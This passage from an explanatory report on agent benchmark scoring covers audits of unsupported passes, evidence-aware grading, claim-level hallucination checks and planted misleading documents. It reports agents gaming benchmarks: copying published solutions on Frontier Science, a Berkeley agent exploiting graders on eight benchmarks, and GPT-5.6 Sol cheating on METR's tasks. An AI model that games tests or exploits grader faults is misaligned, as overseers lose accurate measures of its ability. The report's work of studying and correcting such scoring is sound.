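| AgentDojo (tasks that also test security) | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
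| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |

The AndroidWorld range is wide mainly because the records often lack the phone's state at the end of the task. The reported 61.0% could be accurate, but nobody can confirm it from those records. On τ³-bench, nearly every outcome could be decided, but the reported score is six points above the upper limit because the records conflicted with the benchmark's verdict in 24 cases. The audit left AppWorld's reported score unchanged.

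Missing records affect model judges too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* had two judges audit runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 verdicts by one judge and 13 by the other, and roughly halved the number of wrongly rejected runs that each detected. Extra material in a record can be just as misleading, as in the τ-bench files that listed the grader's actions as the agent's.

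The three audits define a doubtful pass differently, so their percentages can't be compared or added. Cao and colleagues count it as a corrupt success when an agent makes the right change to a database but misstates the refund policy, even though the stored database supports the pass. An agent that types a remembered number where the task asked for a calculation may break no company policy and leave a complete record, but it can fail the tracing check of Sediqin and colleagues. Gao and Zhou treat the outcome of a phone task as unknown if the benchmark didn't save the phone's final state, even if the agent did everything properly.

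### An audit of 2,385 trajectories

In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues audited a larger set of benchmarks, looking specifically for shortcuts that raised a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* covers 2,385 trajectories from 15 agent benchmarks. A model judge marked a trajectory as positive only if there was evidence that the benchmark had left a shortcut open, that the shortcut had affected the result, and that the grader had given credit for it. A trajectory did not count if the agent opened a file it should not have seen but did not use it.

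The counts add up to 431 positive trajectories, or 18%. That average is not very informative, because one benchmark accounts for most of them.

| Group of trajectories | Audited | Positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Groups chosen because they looked suspicious | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
| All others | 1,377 | 21 | 1.5% |

Frontier Science is a set of science problems from OpenAI meant to require independent analysis. All 494 of its audited trajectories were passes, drawn from 960 runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6. In most of the positive cases, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. This replaced the reasoning that the benchmark was supposed to measure, though finding a paper would be legitimate, even necessary, in a test of literature search. The rates were similar for both models, at 65.0%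 and 69.7%.

The third row covers groups from five benchmarks, and its rate is weak evidence about those benchmarks as a whole. The last row is more encouraging because five of its groups had no positive trajectories. How often unsupported passes occur seems to depend heavily on what a benchmark lets the agent access.

Shao and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science trajectories. The judge flagged 31, and people agreed that 29 of those had copied from a source. It missed 9 others that people had identified, so the count of 331 may be too low. In three more trajectories, the model used no tools and had apparently memorised the answer. The audit leaves such cases out because the run itself shows no shortcut.

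The audit also measures how much a shortcut raises a score, using the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Scores run from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues calculate the gap only where they have a suitable comparison, such as a second run after someone has repaired the benchmark. They had five such cases, with gaps of 0.447, 0.621, 0.835, 0.859 and 1.00.

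The smallest gap is in Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The largest comes from a grader that gave full credit to an empty submission. Two of the other cases come from another benchmark's developers, and one is a test that the researchers built themselves. Five cases selected in this way show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they are not an estimate of the average effect.

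In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that an agent built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used shortcuts of this kind to score highly on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any of the tasks.

### What to do with a run in which the agent cheated

Once an evaluator has found such runs, it has to decide how to score them, and that decision can matter more than the rest of the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the estimated time people need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two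 hours.

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. This was also the model with the most untraceable passes in the ALE audit, although the two definitions differ. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

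| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR's standard rule is to count the cheating runs as failures, which amounts to assuming that the agent could not have completed those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes amounts to assuming that it could have completed them all. METR's rule is better suited to a test of legitimate work, but it may understate the ability of an agent that cheats on tasks it could have solved.

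Leaving the runs out removes some of the most useful evidence. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon, which is why the interval became so wide. The remaining runs were not a random sample, because the agent's behaviour determined which ones stayed in.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and says a figure as high as 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

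## Scoring the evidence together with the answer

Audits find unsupported answers only after a benchmark has passed them. A benchmark can instead give credit only if an answer matches the key and identified evidence supports it. A program can apply this rule to short factual answers with little effort, though the rule also denies credit to some answers that the agent worked out properly. Long reports take much more work to score because every claim must be checked.

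### Early rules

Scoring evidence together with the answer is older than language-model agents. TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems organised by NIST, began a question-answering track in 1999. Systems had to return each answer with the identifier of a document. From the track's second year, human assessors could mark an answer "unsupported" if it was correct but the document didn't establish it. A strict score counted these answers as wrong and a lenient score counted them as right, so readers could see how much unsupported answers affected the results.

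In FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, systems had to check claims against Wikipedia and label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, the main score gave credit only if the system also returned a complete set of sentences that established the label. The developers' best system got 50.9% of the labels right, but its score fell to 31.9% when the evidence had to be right too.

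KILT, a 2021 collection of 11 datasets that share one copy of Wikipedia, listed source pages for each answer. A system earned credit for a correct answer only if it ranked all the listed pages at the top of its search results. A program can apply this rule without interpreting any text, but the rule doesn't test whether the system used the pages. It also denies credit to a system that found good evidence on an unlisted page.

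### The museum question under a joint rule

Let c be 1 if the answer matches the key and s be 1 if the evidence supports it, and let each otherwise be 0. The joint score is c × s. The four runs at the museum question then score as follows:

| Run | Matches the key (c) | Evidence supports it (s) | Key alone | Key and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: found 1987 in an archive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: guessed 1987, invented a source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
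| C: reported that it could not find the year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: stated 1986 with confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with 60 runs like A and 40 like C still scores 60%, while an agent with 60 runs like B and 40 like D drops from 60% to zero. Runs like C and D still receive the same score unless the benchmark also penalises wrong answers.

B's score depends on how the benchmark identifies evidence. An assessor applying TREC's rule would look for the cited source and not find it. A program applying KILT's rule would ignore the citation and check B's search results. If one of B's searches had returned the right archive page, B would pass even if it had guessed the year without opening the page. Run A would fail if its archive was not on the list.

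### PANINI-DR's measure of support

A version from October 2026 searches everything that the agent collected, so it needs no list of approved pages. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, compare a research agent of that name with seven others. All eight systems used the same language model, gpt-oss-120b, and searched the same fixed collections of documents. Each answer goes through four steps:

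1. A model judge compares the answer with the key three times, and the majority verdict determines whether it is correct.
2. A program splits the answer into checkable parts, such as the items in a list.
3. The program gathers the evidence that the system saved, including search results, pages it read and quotations checked against their source. It leaves out the agent's own reasoning, which could contain the answer without any source for it.
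4. The program looks for each part in this evidence, using fixed rules that allow for variant forms of names, numbers and dates. Every part has to occur.

Turali and colleagues call the result observed support. With c and s defined as above for each of N questions,

observed support = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_N s_N) / N.

The table shows how much of each system's official score remains when the evidence is scored together with the answer. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, supplied 150 questions. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining facts from several articles.

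| System | BrowseComp-Plus, official → supported | FRAMES, official → supported |
|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 73.3% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 66.1% |
| SLEUTH | 57.3% → 54.0% | 77.2% → 55.2% |
| IterResearch | 54.7% → 51.3% | 70.5% → 45.9% |
| Open Deep Search | 53.3% → 51.3% | 76.0% → 47.6% |
| HyMem | 48.7% → 46.7% | 70.8% → 36.7% |
| Omni-Decision | 47.3% → 45.3% | 64.6% → 53.9% |
| Re-TRAC | 39.3% → 14.0% | 64.9% → 46.1% |
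| PyRAG | 27.3% → 26.0% | 61.9% → 46.6% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, every system except Re-TRAC lost less than four points. On FRAMES, the losses ranged from 10.7 to 34.1 points and changed the ranking. HyMem fell from fourth place to last, and Omni-Decision rose from seventh to third. HyMem answered 154 FRAMES questions without retrieving anything, which explains part of its loss. On a third benchmark, MoNaCo, where many answers are lists, PANINI-DR moved from fifth place to first.

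Re-TRAC's large loss on BrowseComp-Plus is weak evidence about the quality of its research, because the system saves its citations but not the output of its tools, which left the program little evidence to search. Comparing systems by observed support is fair only if they keep similar records, and PANINI-DR has an advantage because its designers built it to store the evidence for each finding.

### Supported answers that lose credit

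One FRAMES question asks how old the US president's wife was when Egypt and Israel signed the Camp David Accords. PANINI-DR found that Rosalynn Carter was born on 18 August 1927 and that the accords were signed on 17 September 1978, and calculated that she was 51. The number 51 did not appear on any of the three pages it had opened, so the answer received no credit for support.

Turali and colleagues therefore added a second check for their own system, similar to tracing computed values in a trajectory. The check confirms that a calculation's inputs appear in the sources, then repeats the calculation. This restored credit on 51 FRAMES questions and raised PANINI-DR's supported score from 66.1% to 72.3%. Nearly half of the 13 points PANINI-DR had lost were for answers it had calculated from sources. The other systems' records don't contain equivalent calculations, so nobody can tell how much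 of their lost credit the same check would restore.

The text search can also give credit wrongly. A bare number passes if it occurs anywhere in the saved evidence, even in a passage unrelated to the question. An agent that gave someone's age as 51 from memory would pass if one of its saved pages mentioned 51 delegates.

To test support in context, Turali and colleagues had one model split each answer into claims and another read the saved evidence and judge whether it supported each claim. They rebuilt each answer from the accepted claims and graded it again. On FRAMES, PANINI-DR then scored 73.2%, SLEUTH 67.1% and HyMem 43.6%. SLEUTH lost about 10 points under this check, compared with 22 under the text search, probably in part because the judging model accepted paraphrases. HyMem still lost 27, so strict matching is not the main reason for its low supported score.

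A fresh copy of gpt-oss-120b also answered questions from each system's saved evidence. It could not search, and it was allowed to abstain. With HyMem's evidence, it answered 43.9% of the FRAMES questions correctly, far below the 70.8% HyMem itself scored. With PANINI-DR's evidence, it answered 69.4% correctly.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

An answer key usually covers one fact in a long report, such as the year a museum wing opened. Requiring evidence for that year still leaves claims about the architect, the cost and the donor unchecked.

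Claim checking covers the whole text. A model splits the text into atomic claims, each making a single statement. A program then fetches the source cited for each claim, and a model judges whether the source supports it.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The benchmark has no answer key, and its prompt tells the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

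For each claim, the checker searches the web up to five times, with five results per search. It downloads the full text of selected sources, including PDFs, and gives the judge the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. The judge decides whether the reference is correct and whether its content supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checked.

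One failed claim was that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the SimpleQA paper, which requires answers that don't change over time. The paper exists and the citation details were correct, so a checker that only tested whether the reference existed would have passed the claim.

On programming tasks, Fan and colleagues judge the whole response, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in it. A response fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

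Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best of the configurations tested, with an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode averaged 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These averages combine rates per claim in three subjects with a rate per response in programming. Claude's rate with search ranged from 29.2% to 33.0% in those three subjects. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

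Web search was much better at preventing false references than at preventing unsupported content. On the research questions, the two kinds of failure occurred at these rates:

| Model | Wrong reference, without → with search | Unsupported content, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. So a model could find the right paper without being able to check its details.

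Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. Many search tools rank documents by how similar their text is to the query. A search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom will return papers that mention both, including papers that found no such effect. The agent can then cite a paper on the right subject that contradicts its claim.

### What the rates count

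Two other studies also found many claims without adequate support. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited search engines that write answers and agents that write research reports. It split each text into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which ones supported it. Large fractions of the statements had no support in the listed sources, and citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

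In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by collecting 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same companies. When a response used web search, they checked each atomic claim against the cited pages and then against search results the response had not cited.

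| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Claim with a citation, or a whole response for code | A wrong reference or unsupported content; for code, something that doesn't exist | 30.2% for the best configuration |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citation | The source doesn't support the statement | 20–60%, depending on the system |
| Amani and colleagues | Atomic claim | No cited page or search result supports the claim | At least 15–20% |

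These rates can't show which kind of system is most reliable, because each has a different denominator. Fan and colleagues extract only claims that come with a reference, so a claim without one doesn't affect the rate. A model could lower its rate by leaving its doubtful claims uncited. Amani and colleagues would still count those claims.

Amani and colleagues found that a further 14% to 53% of the claims they checked from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by search results that the response never cited. A rule that requires a citation would reject these claims, while a rule like PANINI-DR's, which searches all the saved evidence, could accept them. The choice depends on whether the evidence is for an evaluator, who can find the uncited page in the trajectory, or for a user, who sees only the response.

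A benchmark also has to decide how to combine its judgments of a report's claims into one score. Requiring every claim to be supported is usually too strict. If each claim independently has a 70% chance of being supported, only about 3% of ten-claim reports would pass. Scoring the share of supported claims avoids this, but it lets an agent raise its score by adding easy claims. It also counts an error in the main conclusion the same as one in a minor detail.

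### Sources that support a wrong answer

A source can support a false answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents with 100 questions whose answers they must work out from business records. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record names the supplier directly, but two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components. The second condition adds only a short trade-publication review that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication.

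| Model | Accuracy without the misleading document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

One document containing a planted false answer lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. Each model gave the false answer to between 73% and 98% of the questions it had answered correctly without the document. A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7.3 points, but its accuracy had started at 13.0%.

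When GPT-5.4 attempted all 100 questions with the misleading document present, every run retrieved that document and at least one true record. But the agent searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records on 16 questions instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records and the misleading document directly into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly.

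A citation checker would accept "Orison Fabrication" because the review states it plainly, but the answer is wrong according to the answer key. Without the key, a rule based on textual support could even favour the wrong answer. For example, in one group of questions, the agent has to add up costs from several ledgers. The planted document states a false total, while the correct total might not appear in any document.

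Long reports often have no answer key to catch such errors. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one misleading document to the sources for each of 100 research tasks. The share of reports that adopted the document's false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Five models with web search had each classified every one of these documents as misleading when they checked it on its own. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered the share, but not to zero. That agent searched the same sources, including the misleading document.

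Telling the agent to be careful also helps only partly. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the misleading document present from 12% to 28%. More specific instructions to check summaries against records raised it to 64–67%, but they partly told the agent what kind of trap to expect.

### Citations chosen after the answer

An agent may also choose its answer before looking for a source. Suppose it remembers 1987, searches for the museum's name with that year, and cites a newspaper article that confirms it. The answer has real support that the user can check. But the run is weaker evidence that the agent can do archival research, because it searched for a year it already had in mind.

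A trajectory can at least show when the source appeared. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) matches each cited page to the pages seen during the run and finds the step that first returned it. It uses the result to reward useful searches during training, but a benchmark could use the same method to reject citations to pages the agent never encountered. This check would not detect the search for 1987, because the article appeared before the final answer and the trajectory doesn't show when the model settled on the year.

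A stronger test is to change the source and run the task again, as Luo and Peng did when they planted correct and wrong answers. If the agent still answers 1987 after the article is changed to say 1985, it probably relied on something else. It may have found a better source, so someone would still have to read the trajectory.

Correct answers often have supporting evidence, but an answer can be correct without support or wrong despite it. In the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, accuracy was 69.1% when the evidence established the expected relations between people, places or other entities. It was 30.8% when the evidence identified only the entities, and 18.0% when it contained none of the expected items. Some of the correct answers in that last group may have had other good evidence, because the list of expected items didn't cover every valid way to reach an answer.

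### Errors and cost

A claim checker is a model judge with a harder task than comparing two short answers. To test theirs, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The checker matched the students' shared verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older method that reads only search-result excerpts matched their verdict on 81.8% of content, so access to the full text helped.

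These errors can noticeably change a reported rate. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones, the usual correction for these errors lowers a reported 30% of unsupported claims to 25%. The actual error rates may differ between subjects, and Fan and colleagues tested agreement with people only on research questions.

The labelling took the students around ten hours. An automatic checker takes much less effort, but the work still grows with every claim. The ten responses contained about 12 claims each. At that rate, three answers to each of the 750 questions outside programming would contain about 27,000 claims for a single model. Fan and colleagues limited the work to 100 questions in each of the three subjects and five claims per answer, or at most 4,500 claims. Even that could require 22,500 searches if every claim needed the maximum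 of five, while a benchmark with an answer key needs 750 comparisons for 750 questions.

### When a key is enough

An answer key alone is enough when the task is only to produce the right output. A user who wants a sum or a working program may not care how the agent got it, as long as the key or the tests are sound. A key is also enough for a test of factual knowledge such as SimpleQA, which measures the ability to recall an answer without a source.

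An answer key can also be enough to compare research agents if the questions are hard to guess or answer from memory. In PANINI-DR's comparison on BrowseComp-Plus, requiring supporting evidence created a tie for third place and swapped the last two systems, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. The swap happened because Re-TRAC had missing records. On FRAMES, the same requirement moved HyMem from fourth to last. A benchmark's developers can therefore start by checking the evidence for a sample of passing answers. If almost all of them have support, checking the rest is unlikely to change the ranking much. If many don't, the pass rate is a poor measure of research, and the developers need to score the evidence too.
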